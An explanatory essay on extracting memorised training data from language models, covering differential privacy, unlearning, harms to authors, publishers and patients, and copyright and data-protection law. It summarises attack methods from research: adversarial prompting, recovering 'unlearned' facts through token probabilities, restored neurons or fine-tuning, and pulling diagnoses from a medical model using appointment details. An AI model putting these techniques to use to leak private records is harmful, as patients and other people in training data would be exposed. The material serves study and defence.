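Training for fewer passes over the same data also reduces memorisation, but developers have a strong reason not to. Nasr and colleagues point out that Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, outperforms a 13-billion-parameter model trained on half as many. The smaller model is also cheaper to run, but training on that many tokens often means repeating text.

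There is also a commercial argument for reducing memorisation. GPT-Neo 6B could output nearly a gigabyte of its training text, and the model compresses to a few gigabytes, so the researchers estimate that about 10% of its capacity holds memorised text. They don't know whether the model would perform better or worse without that text.

### A guarantee, and its price

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in a single example. For any outcome S, the guarantee is

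P(S | D) ≤ e^ε × P(S | D′) + δ

S can be any event that depends on the model, such as "an attacker with $300 obtains this passage". The smaller ε and δ are, the less the example can change the probability of S.

Google's VaultGemma, an open model with one billion parameters released in September 2025, has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about 1 in 9 billion. Since e² is about 7.4, an attacker's chance of obtaining a passage that occurs in only one 1,024-token training example is at most 7.4 times the chance with a model trained without that example, plus 1 in 9 billion. This limit applies to the whole attack, however many queries the attacker sends, so a larger budget would barely improve the chance of recovering a long random password.

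The protection weakens quickly if the text is repeated. If it appears in ten separate examples, ε becomes 20 and the multiplier rises from 7.4 to about 485 million. The copied runs from Comma occurred a median of 25 times, so differential privacy would guarantee almost no protection for text like that unless the developer removed the duplicates first.

To get the guarantee, developers cap how much each example can adjust the weights, then add random noise to the combined adjustment. The noise hides individual examples, but it also makes general patterns harder to learn. Google found no detectable memorisation when it prompted VaultGemma with 50-token extracts from its training data. It also said models trained this way perform about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Few companies would accept that performance in a flagship product, though it could be reasonable for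 a small model trained on medical records.

### Making a model forget

Unlearning is meant to remove chosen material from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. If it worked, a provider could respond to a complaint by deleting one person's details or one author's books. Evidence from 2026 suggests most current methods only make the material harder to extract.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst trained a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, on facts about 200 invented authors. They then used four fine-tuning methods to make it forget two of the authors, who were the subject of 40 questions. On the standard measure, which compares the model's behaviour with that of a model never trained on those two authors, three of the methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 and the fourth scored 0.765.

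The researchers then had a second model write and revise questions in eight styles to draw out the facts. Between 72.8% and 84.3% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% before any unlearning. If every attack cost the same and each retry had the same chance of success, unlearning would have raised the average cost of recovering a fact by only 4% to 20%.

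The true increase could be larger, because the scoring was rough. An automatic judge counted any answer scoring above 0.2 out of 1 as a leak. When a person checked ten answers, the judge was right about seven. It had counted two wrong answers as leaks and missed one real leak. In one of the paper's examples, the model gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A model with no training data about him might have guessed the same. Running the same attacks on a model that was not trained on the two authors would show how many of the successes were guesses.

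Plain translations of the questions into seven languages produced leaks 2.95% of the time. Gupta and colleagues scored these answers differently, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the low figure suggests that unlearning protects against some casual questions.

Other studies avoid the guessing problem by looking inside the model or training it further. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that seemed to have unlearned a set of postcodes. The researchers recovered 97% of the postcodes from the scores the model gave to possible next tokens. A postcode is much harder to guess than the birthplace of someone called Al-Kuwaiti, so this is better evidence that the information was still in the model.

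Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in November 2026 about 23 models trained to forget hacking knowledge, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Some of the models did little better than chance on a multiple-choice test. But when the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the written answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right one first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning. In a few models, restoring several dozen of about 460,000 neurons recovered some of the lost answers.

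Hidden information is safer behind an API than in a model that anyone can download, because API customers can't restore neurons and many providers don't return token probabilities. A fine-tuning service weakens that protection. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to remove, then tested them on other removed facts that couldn't be worked out from the first set. Accuracy on those other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

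Even actually deleting a fact may not be enough if the model can work it out from others. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports much deeper forgetting, with little loss of general ability, from also removing some of the related facts.

Another approach is to keep facts out of the weights from the start. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a model that looks facts up in an external memory, so its operator can delete a fact by deleting the entry. The model passed the kind of forgetting test that Gupta and colleagues found too easy, so it still needs testing against determined questioning. The design is meant for separate facts, so a novel that the model memorised during training would remain in its weights.

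## Who is harmed by cheap extraction, and how badly?

Cheap extraction is dangerous only if it gives the attacker something that would be harder to get another way. Anyone can buy or look up most of the text that researchers have recovered from production models. The main exception is text from models trained on private records, but an attacker usually has to know something about the victim to extract much of it.

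### Buying the book or searching for the page

Authors may have a legal claim over the copying of their books, but they are unlikely to lose many readers to extraction. A nearly complete copy of the first *Harry Potter* novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $120, while a new paperback usually costs less than $20. The copy from Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $2.44 but left out almost a quarter of the words. Library copies are free, and so are pirated ones, though those are illegal.

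Extraction is an even worse way to get a public web page. A search engine finds the page in seconds for free, and the searcher chooses which page to read. The passages from the $200 attack on ChatGPT cost at most a cent or two each, but the attacker could not choose which ones it returned.

An attacker who targets a particular news article recovers very little of it. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in the copyright case brought by The New York Times and other news publishers, describes a test in which the company's expert sent ChatGPT more than 9,400 adversarial prompts about 19 articles. ChatGPT reproduced an average of 2.3% of each article. At $0.0005 a query, the roughly 495 prompts per article would cost about 25 cents and recover about 23 words of a 1,000-word story. OpenAI wanted a low figure, and a more determined attacker might recover more,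 but subscribing would still be an easier way to read the newspaper.

### Text that has left the web

Extraction is more useful when the original is unavailable. For example, if a newspaper deletes a story about someone's old arrest, a model trained before the deletion may still be able to reproduce it.

But deleted text often survives elsewhere. The public training sets that Nasr and colleagues searched are old copies of the web, and they keep pages that their owners have since taken down. An attacker could search those copies for the arrest story and get the exact wording. The model becomes the best source only when the text has also disappeared from archives and public datasets, and by then an outsider is unlikely to be able to confirm that the output is real.

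Licensed text is a clearer case. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that, according to the publishers' filings, OpenAI obtained a collection of more than 1.8 million New York Times articles under a licence limited to non-commercial education, research and technology development. A model that reproduced such a collection would give its customers text they would normally have to pay for. Outsiders can't buy access to confidential material, such as a company's support emails or a clinic's notes, so extraction could be their only way to get it short of breaking in.

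### Personal details in ChatGPT's output

Nasr and colleagues checked 15,000 ChatGPT outputs for personal details. About 2,955 seemed to contain some, and about 2,535 of those contained real details that also appeared in the researchers' collection of public text. That is 85.8% of the outputs that looked personal and 16.9% of all those tested.

Both percentages describe outputs, so 16.9% is not a given person's chance of exposure. The researchers say they recovered information on "dozens" of people, but they don't explain how that fits with more than 2,500 outputs. The difference is probably partly due to their broad definition of personal information, which included web addresses, social media handles and fax numbers, many of which belong to businesses.

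Some of the matches may also be coincidences. The researchers searched for short strings here without applying the 50-token rule, and a common name will appear somewhere in nine terabytes of text whether or not the model copied it. A coincidental match is much less likely for an email address or phone number.

If "dozens" means about 50 people, the attack cost $4 per person, but the attacker couldn't choose which people. If the training data mentioned 100 million people, which is only a guess, and all were equally likely to turn up, any particular person's chance of being among the 50 would be one in two million.

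The risk varies greatly from person to person. Someone whose email signature appears on hundreds of archived web pages is far more exposed than someone mentioned once. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that average scores can hide leakage concentrated in individual records. Measuring one person's exposure would require a test aimed at that person, with a comparison group of people who were not in the training data.

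The $200 figure has already caused some confusion. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining regurgitation* that a draft Council of Europe report cites a study in which extracting email signatures cost around $200. If this is the ChatGPT study, the $200 covered everything the attack recovered, including the poems and software licences, and would not have bought any particular person's signature.

### Passwords and keys in public datasets

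Training data contains many working passwords, which can do much more damage than phone numbers if extracted. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports a search of every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Across 6,003 datasets, the search found 221,303 different credentials that still worked.

Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, sells software that finds leaked credentials, so it benefits from reporting a large number. Hugging Face's chief technology officer contributed code to the scanning software, which suggests that the site took the work seriously but doesn't independently confirm the count. Many of the credentials protect very little. Most of the database logins seem to belong to tutorials and hobby projects, and the typical MongoDB database behind them held only 2.8 megabytes. Other leaks are serious,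 including 223 GitHub tokens that let the holder change somebody else's code.

Anyone can download these datasets, so a thief could scan them as Truffle Security did and copy every key exactly. A model might get one character wrong, which would make the key useless. For the credentials in this count, extraction from a model therefore adds almost nothing to the danger.

The scan also doesn't show that any model can output the keys. A model could do so only if a developer trained it on the dataset without filtering the key out and the model memorised it. Many datasets on Hugging Face have probably never been used to train a large model.

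Repetition in training data could make memorisation more likely in some cases. Somebody working with a Brazilian lending company's systems pasted code containing a live Amazon cloud key into a chatbot. The conversation ended up in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection that other users copied about 18 times. The passages that the open model Comma reproduced had typically occurred about 25 times in its training data, so 18 copies might be enough for a model to memorise the key if they all reached the same training set and nobody removed the duplicates.

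Academic work provides the best evidence that a model can output this kind of string. ChatGPT produced a real bitcoin address, and the GPT-2 study recovered a few random strings. Neither result amounts to a stolen password. People share a bitcoin address, like an account number, to receive payments, and knowing it doesn't let anyone spend the money.

A credential's owner can cancel it, which isn't possible with a secret such as a medical diagnosis. A key that worked when a developer collected the training data may therefore no longer work by the time the model goes on sale.

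Ordinary leaks can also expose far more people than the dozens in the ChatGPT study. Ayrey says one credential in the scan gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information covering an estimated 3.7% of the world's population, which is roughly 300 million people.

### How often ordinary users see copied text

Attack results say little about what happens when people use a chatbot normally. The most widely quoted figure for ordinary use is a "regurgitation rate" of 0.00012%, which comes from OpenAI's September 2026 court brief. The company's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 word-for-word copies:

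24 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.0000012 = 0.00012%

That is one conversation in about 833,000. According to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates, from 0.00011% for The New York Times and the Daily News group down to 0.000002% for The Intercept. The two sides therefore roughly agree on the count, but disagree about what it shows and whether the right conversations were available to count.

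The rate covers only word-for-word copying of articles that the publishers are suing over. It leaves out paraphrases, books, code, personal details and journalism from anyone else. The longest copies were 29 and 43 words, so few of the 24 can have reached the usual threshold of 50 tokens (about 38 words).

The 20 million conversations also include requests for recipes or homework help. A publisher would probably care more about the rate among people who asked for one of its articles, which could be much higher.

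Publishers allege that OpenAI destroyed about a third of user conversation data in the month after The New York Times sued, according to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*. They argue that people using ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete their chats. PPC Land reported that a request for sanctions against OpenAI was still pending in September 2026.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a third of all conversations were missing and they contained copied articles ten times as often as the rest. The true rate would be

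(2/3 × 0.00012%) + (1/3 × 0.0012%) = 0.00048%

or about one conversation in 208,000. Copying would be four times as common as OpenAI reported and still very rare.

Even a very low rate can produce many copies when so many people use the product. Tobitt (2025) reports in *OpenAI ordered to share 20 million ChatGPT user logs with news publishers* that the sample was less than 0.05% of the logs OpenAI had stored. That implies more than 40 billion conversations, which would contain about 48,000 copies at the reported rate. Most would be a sentence or two long.

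Deliberate attacks on the same publishers' articles recovered only a little more. Experts for three of the publishing groups sent more than 250 million prompts, some to model versions the public can't use. At $0.0005 each, that many prompts would cost $125,000. OpenAI says the experts recovered part of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each, which is under 44 words of a 1,000-word article. The New York Times is suing over about 6 million articles. If the share was close to 2.6% for the Times, the experts recovered part of around 157,000 of them.

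These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 2023 results for ChatGPT, which copied about 0.02% of its output under ordinary prompts and about 3% under attack. The 2023 results are shares of tokens that matched any public text, while the court figure is a share of conversations and covers only certain news articles.

### Models trained on private records

Companies and hospitals increasingly train models further on their own data. If such a model leaks that data, the attacker may get information that isn't publicly available.

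The most worrying evidence comes from Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family doctors. They then asked it to write notes about particular patients, gave it different amounts of information about each, and checked whether the notes it wrote revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses.

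The scores below range from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfectly separating patients who have a diagnosis from those who don't). The last column compares them with scores for similar patients whose notes were not in the training data.

| What the attacker knows | Average score | Gain from being in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, job and family details | 0.528 | 0.000 |
| The same, plus the patient's name | 0.568 | 0.020 |
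| The same, plus some of their medicines | 0.593 | 0.024 |
| Name, date of birth and details of the latest appointment | 0.739 | 0.223 |

A stranger who knew only public facts about a patient learned almost nothing. The risk to the patient rose sharply if the person knew the date, place and doctor of the patient's last visit, all of which could be in an appointment reminder. With those details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained text copied from the patient's records, and the scores reached 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV.

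A controlling partner who sees an appointment reminder on the kitchen table would learn something new from the model, because they can't open the patient's file. Billing staff might also know the appointment details, but some of them can already open the file. At GPT-6 Sol's list price, a 1,000-token note would cost about a cent, so the partner's main difficulty would be getting access to the model.

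The results need some qualification because Ronaghi and colleagues found that 36% of the copied tokens were standard wording, such as lists of symptoms the patient didn't have. They also trained the model only on patients with at least one of the sensitive diagnoses, and tested it without the further training that turns it into a chat assistant.

The accuracy figures would also be lower in a normal population. When a generated note disclosed an abortion, it was right 98% of the time, but about half the patients in the test had had one, compared with 7.79% of all patients in the training data. With the same error rates, about 80% of the disclosures would be right at that lower share, and fewer still among patients in general. A suspicious partner may still act on a disclosure that could be wrong.

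In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to diagnose illnesses, using 10,000 hospital records from Yale. Given the openings of those records, the model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. At least some of the names may belong to staff, which makes them less alarming. The paper's example is a doctor's signature on a scan report.

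Li and colleagues also read 200 of the outputs themselves and found 30 pieces of protected information that the automatic screening software had missed, along with 98 other sensitive details, including histories of drug and alcohol use.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) found much less leakage in several models trained on 26,306 discharge reports from a Munich hospital. The researchers prompted the models with the words before each person's name. When the models always chose the most probable token, the smallest Llama model gave one correct name both before and after this training, and an 8-billion-parameter version went from 13 correct names to 8. A model that has not been trained on the reports will sometimes guess a common name correctly, so counting correct names without also testing the models before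 this training would have overstated the leak.

The training method probably explains part of the difference. Ronaghi and colleagues trained their model to predict whole notes, including names. Szep and colleagues trained theirs to write treatment plans, and the names appeared only in the input. A hospital could reduce its risk by using the second method, but some risk would remain. When the researchers also supplied the first letter of each name, the smallest Llama model's correct answers rose from 25 before training to 91 after it, though both totals covered only 15 different names.

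These were all open models. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested a production model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*. They fine-tuned it through Google's API on medical conversations with invented personal details, then gave it only a person's name and asked for the email address. The correct address was among its first five guesses 4.55% of the time, up from 3.18% before fine-tuning. With 50 guesses, the rate was 13.18%, up from 5.45%.

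Most of the success with five guesses therefore came from the fact that people often put their names in their email addresses. The gain with 50 guesses is more serious, since an attacker can email 50 addresses for almost nothing. Dates of birth were much safer. In the same kind of test on an open model, Furukawa and Oprea's 50 guesses included the right date less than 0.4% of the time.

### Has anyone used extraction to do harm?

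There appears to be no well-documented case of a criminal extracting memorised training data from a production model and using it against someone. Researchers, or experts for the two sides in a lawsuit, carried out all the attacks described above. The large campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI have reported were attempts to copy the companies' models' abilities, and those attackers wanted new answers rather than memorised text.

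The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. An extraction attack can look like ordinary paid use, and a victim who receives a threatening call can't tell that the caller got the number from a chatbot. But for criminals who want personal data in bulk, the credentials in public datasets are a much easier place to start.

Some researchers think the low cost is already a danger. Nasr and colleagues warn developers not to use language models for privacy-sensitive purposes "without extreme safeguards". They argue that a company can test a model, find almost no leakage and release it, and an outsider with a few hundred dollars can then discover that the tests were wrong. This happened with ChatGPT, and the company can't take back what the outsider has already copied.

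The opposing view is that an attacker gains little because most recoverable text is already public. Recovered text appears mostly public partly because researchers can confirm a passage only by finding it in public text. A better argument for this view is that models mostly memorise text that is repeated often, which is seldom secret.

The second view fits the evidence better for a general chatbot trained mainly on web pages, but it doesn't fit a model trained on patients' notes, because those notes were never public and an attacker may need only an appointment reminder to extract them.

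## Why does the cost of extraction matter in law?

Copyright and data protection law can apply to a model that nobody has used to cause harm. In the United States, an unauthorised copy of a novel can infringe copyright even if nobody reads it, and European data protection law covers personal details that are already public. In both fields, the outcome may depend on how easily someone can extract the text from the model, so the cost of extraction can be evidence.

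### Is a model a copy of the books it can recite?

Most American lawsuits over AI and copyright concern the copies developers made to train their models. When Lemley and Cooper (2026) reviewed the law in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, US courts had not answered the separate question of whether the finished model is also a copy.

If a model contains a copy of a novel, the developer infringes by making the model, unless a defence such as fair use applies. If the model is open, anyone who downloads it makes another copy. Courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and The New York Times has asked for this in its case against OpenAI.

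The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it, either directly or with a machine. A computer file qualifies, even though it consists of ones and zeros. Model weights are harder to classify, because nobody can identify which weights hold a particular page, and the same prompt may return that page on one attempt and different text on the next.

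Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it as soon as training ends, and that a prompt only reveals what is already there. They count a text as memorised if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. They take no position on whether the copy is lawful or who should win the pending cases.

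After The New York Times sued, OpenAI and others argued in defence that the newspaper had manipulated ChatGPT into producing its articles. The economist Tyler Cowen made the same point by joking that if you measure a toothpick in exactly the right way and convert the number into text, you can find today's lead article in its length.

The toothpick comparison fails because the measuring instructions would have to contain the whole article, whereas most of the information about a memorised passage comes from the model. Someone who needs 1,000 tries to extract a 50-token passage supplies about 10 bits by retrying, since 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. Picking the same 50 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 would take about 750 bits. Extracting any passage of a Dan Brown novel that Llama 3.1 70B had not been trained on took at least 70 bits.

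*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), by Adi Haviv and colleagues, raises a different objection. It compares extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, which carries information about what the person saw but yields a recognisable picture only after further processing. Lemley and Cooper reply that a separate system draws the picture from the scan, whereas the model being tested writes out the memorised text itself. Their reply seems right when the model produces the passage from a short prompt.

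### When extraction takes effort

A. Feder Cooper co-wrote both papers, but the effort needed for extraction matters much more in the second. Its other author, the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley, has represented Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026. Lemley and Cooper predict that US courts will find a copy only if someone can extract the work with "relatively little effort". If extraction takes thousands of attempts, they think the model likely contains no copy in the legal sense, even if it has memorised the text in the technical sense.

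| Text and model | Effort | Copy under Cooper and Grimmelmann? | Copy under Lemley and Cooper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First *Harry Potter* novel, Llama 3.1 70B | One short prompt, with the same result each time | Yes | Yes |
| First *Harry Potter* novel, Gemini 2.5 Pro | $2.44, with no refusals to bypass | Yes | Probably |
| A 50-token passage that appears once in a million queries | About 3 million queries, or $1,500 | Yes, if it is a substantial portion of the work | Probably not |
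| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B | No significant part after thousands of tries | No evidence of one | No |

Lemley and Cooper discuss the two Llama examples themselves. The answers for Gemini and for the one-in-a-million passage are inferences from their reasoning.

The Gemini extraction appears to have taken little effort by any ordinary standard, since the researchers only had to ask the model to continue. Google could reply that finding the best settings cost far more than $2.44, and that the researchers chose a book another model was known to have memorised. That would be a fair reply to a claim that Gemini recites most books, but it doesn't make this book harder to extract now that the settings are known.

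The two positions differ on a passage that takes millions of queries to extract. Even a one-in-a-million chance of producing it is far too high for a lucky guess, so the model must have learned the passage from its training data. But Lemley and Cooper point out that the other 999,999 outputs are not stored in the model. If the model composes those as it goes, it seems odd to treat the one that matches differently. They compare such a model to something that holds the ingredients but not the finished dish.

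The cost of extraction is a difficult legal test because it depends on the method used. A passage that appears once in 1,000 random tries may still be by far the most likely continuation, because each of the other 999 outputs is much less likely. A deterministic method such as beam search will then often find it in a single run. A court could therefore find that the same weights contain a copy if it considers what a researcher with full access can do, but not if it considers what a paying customer can do.

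The test also makes a model's legal status depend on the progress of research. When someone publishes a cheaper attack, a model that contained no copy last month may contain one now, although its weights have not changed. Lemley and Cooper accept this consequence but call the result unsatisfying and would prefer a rule about what a model outputs.

Their paper gives no threshold in dollars, and one would work badly because the same queries can cost 80 times as much on one model as on another. A company presumably could not escape liability just by raising its prices. The number of attempts, the access required and the skill involved are better evidence of effort. A price is useful mainly to summarize these for a judge.

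Difficult extraction could help a developer even if a court found that the model contained a copy. US courts disregard trivial copying, and they consider whether anyone would notice the copied work when deciding what is trivial. Lemley and Cooper suggest extending this to text that nobody can practically extract, since few users would try 1,000 times for something available elsewhere. A thousand short queries cost about 50 cents, so the inconvenience would deter people more than the expense.

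### What courts have decided so far

The clearest ruling that a model contains copies comes from Germany. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely upheld claims by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, against two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songwriters. GEMA argued that the models had memorised the lyrics and reproduced large parts word for word in response to simple queries, according to *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The court held that memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law, and that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible for the outputs.

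OpenAI had relied on an exception that allows copying for text and data mining. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court rejected this argument because a memorised lyric stays in the model and serves no further analysis. Mondaq also quotes a finding that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were "often close to 100%".

Figures like that imply very cheap extraction. If every token of a 200-token lyric had a probability of 99%, the whole lyric would appear in about 13% of replies. Twenty-one queries would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and would cost about 4 cents on GPT-6 Sol. The lyrics would therefore probably count as copies under Lemley and Cooper's test too. This means we can't tell from the case how a German court would treat text that takes thousands of attempts to extract.

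OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when GEMA won a similar case in the lower court against the music generator Suno, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de. The Suno judgment was not final either. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges pointed to a Hungarian case before the EU's Court of Justice, C-250/25, which could settle some of the same questions for the whole EU.

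An English court reached the opposite result in the same month, holding in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. The two rulings may be compatible, because the courts considered different evidence about different kinds of models.

Two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025 that training language models on books was fair use, but neither case involved substantial copying in what users saw. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assumed that Claude had memorised the authors' books, but the authors didn't allege that it had given infringing text to any user. Alsup wrote that they would have a different case if it had. Anthropic later settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

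According to the evidence in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Llama would not produce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even in response to prompts designed to extract training text. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on a record he described as thin, according to PPC Land.

Later research complicates the finding about Llama, because it showed that Llama 3.1 70B had partly memorised a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs. On Cooper and Grimmelmann's view, the model might therefore contain a copy of part of the book, whereas Lemley and Cooper's test would not count passages that can't practically be extracted.

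Other US courts don't have to follow either ruling. The first appeals court decision on AI training, in September 2026, rejected fair use, but it concerned a legal search tool, which the judges distinguished from generative AI.

### Does deliberate prompting count?

The New York Times attached examples of copied articles to its 2023 complaint as Exhibit J. OpenAI accused the newspaper of paying someone to exploit a bug with "deceptive prompts", and the Times called the charge "as irrelevant as it is false", according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). The dispute was still going in March 2026, when Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for the prompts behind the exhibit and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it.

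The publishers have also looked for copying in ordinary use. That month, a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million chat logs that predate its filter against reciting protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). PPC Land reports that experts for the two sides eventually identified 68 alleged copies in 108 million conversations, or about one in 1.6 million. In a parallel case brought by authors, OpenAI says no more than 0.00007% of logs repeated text from their books, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026).

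In July, the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on its sample of 20 million logs. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to preserve other logs and broke court orders. If the court agrees, OpenAI could lose its best evidence about ordinary use, and the results of deliberate prompting would matter more.

OpenAI objects that the adversarial prompts are techniques no ordinary user would think of. This objection is strong on market harm, one of the factors in fair use, because deliberate prompting shows little about how many readers use ChatGPT in place of a newspaper. But deliberate prompting is a sensible way to find out what a model contains, so the objection is weak on whether the model holds a copy.

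US courts have considered the effort of extraction before. When authors sued over Google Books, their experts extracted 16% of a book from Google's short snippets. The appeals court found fair use, noting that this had taken a great deal of labour and produced only disconnected fragments. That court's decisions bind the judge in the New York Times case. OpenAI contrasts the 16% with the average of under 4.4% that the publishers' experts recovered from articles that yielded any text.

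The comparison is useful for assessing market harm, but Google openly held complete scans, so the 16% figure had no bearing on whether a copy existed. An average can also hide a few articles that the model reproduces almost in full. In one of the newspaper's examples, which Cooper and Grimmelmann reproduce, GPT-4 returned several paragraphs of an investigation into New York taxi licences with only small changes.

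The cost of generating new articles may help the publishers more than the cost of extracting existing ones. They calculate that generating a million news-style articles of 500 words would cost about $6,800, or 0.7 cents each. They argue that a flood of such articles would dilute the market for real journalism, an idea that Chhabria discussed in *Kadrey*. Lemley and Cooper say existing cases reject this theory, because lawful competition is not a harm that copyright protects against. If a court accepted the publishers' theory, the cost of extraction would matter much less.

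The US Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI's fair use defence on 3 September 2026. The next day, all sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. In their October reply, the publishers argued that training on their articles was not fair use (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). The judge had not ruled by 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

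Lawyers in copyright cases often cite extraction research that was designed for other purposes. Carlini (2025), in *Privacy copyright and generative models*, finds this worrying because he wrote his papers to show privacy risks, such as a hospital's model revealing patient records. One serious leak is enough to show such a risk, but a court deciding a copyright claim has to know whether the model can output the plaintiff's own work.

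### When a model holds personal data

Cost is already part of the test for personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Information is personal data if it relates to someone who can be identified by means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. Recital 26 lists the cost and time of identification among the factors to consider, together with the available technology. In the 2016 *Breyer* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a means isn't reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it takes so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification appears insignificant.

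Regulators disagreed about whether language models store personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that they don't. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, rejected any such general rule in its Opinion 28/2024 and said regulators must judge each model separately.

The Board considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods, is insignificant. The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, must also be insignificant. Regulators should consider what outsiders as well as the developer might do, what extra information they might have, and what it would cost them to get it.

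The $200 attack on ChatGPT is strong evidence that the 2023 model failed this test. The attack produced contact details for dozens of people, and an attacker who sees a name beside a phone number needs no further work to identify the person. The details were already on the web, but the GDPR protects public personal data too.

A high extraction price proves much less than a low one, because it doesn't measure accidental disclosure. If an auditor spends $300 on ordinary queries and finds no personal data from the training set, the model could still disclose such data 5,000 times in a billion queries, without any of the users who see it paying for an attack.

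Extraction can also be cheap for someone with extra information and almost impossible for someone without it. For example, someone who had seen a patient's appointment reminder could extract far more from the model trained on family doctors' notes than a stranger could. A clinic's lawyers therefore couldn't rely on how hard the attack would be for a stranger.

These figures matter more because of who bears the burden of proof. A copyright plaintiff has to show that the model copied the work, so a single cheap extraction helps. Under the GDPR, the company has to show that it complies, and the European Data Protection Board expects the company to document how it limited personal data in training and tested the model against attacks. One failed attack is weak evidence that a model is anonymous. Differential privacy is better evidence because its guarantee also covers attacks nobody has tried.

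A company whose model isn't anonymous must have a legal basis for running it and must deal with requests to correct or delete data. If the developer trained it unlawfully, a regulator can order changes and, in serious cases, the erasure of the model.

The law may be moving towards making whether data is personal depend on who holds it. In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data can be personal for an organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient that has no reasonable way to identify anyone. Two months later, the European Commission proposed adding a similar principle to the GDPR's definition of personal data. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the change, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council.

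Such a change would make little difference for a model that outputs names and phone numbers, since anyone who reads them can identify the people. It could matter more for a clinic running a model that a hospital trained on notes with the names removed. The clinic could argue that it has no realistic way to identify the patients, even if the hospital could look them up in minutes.
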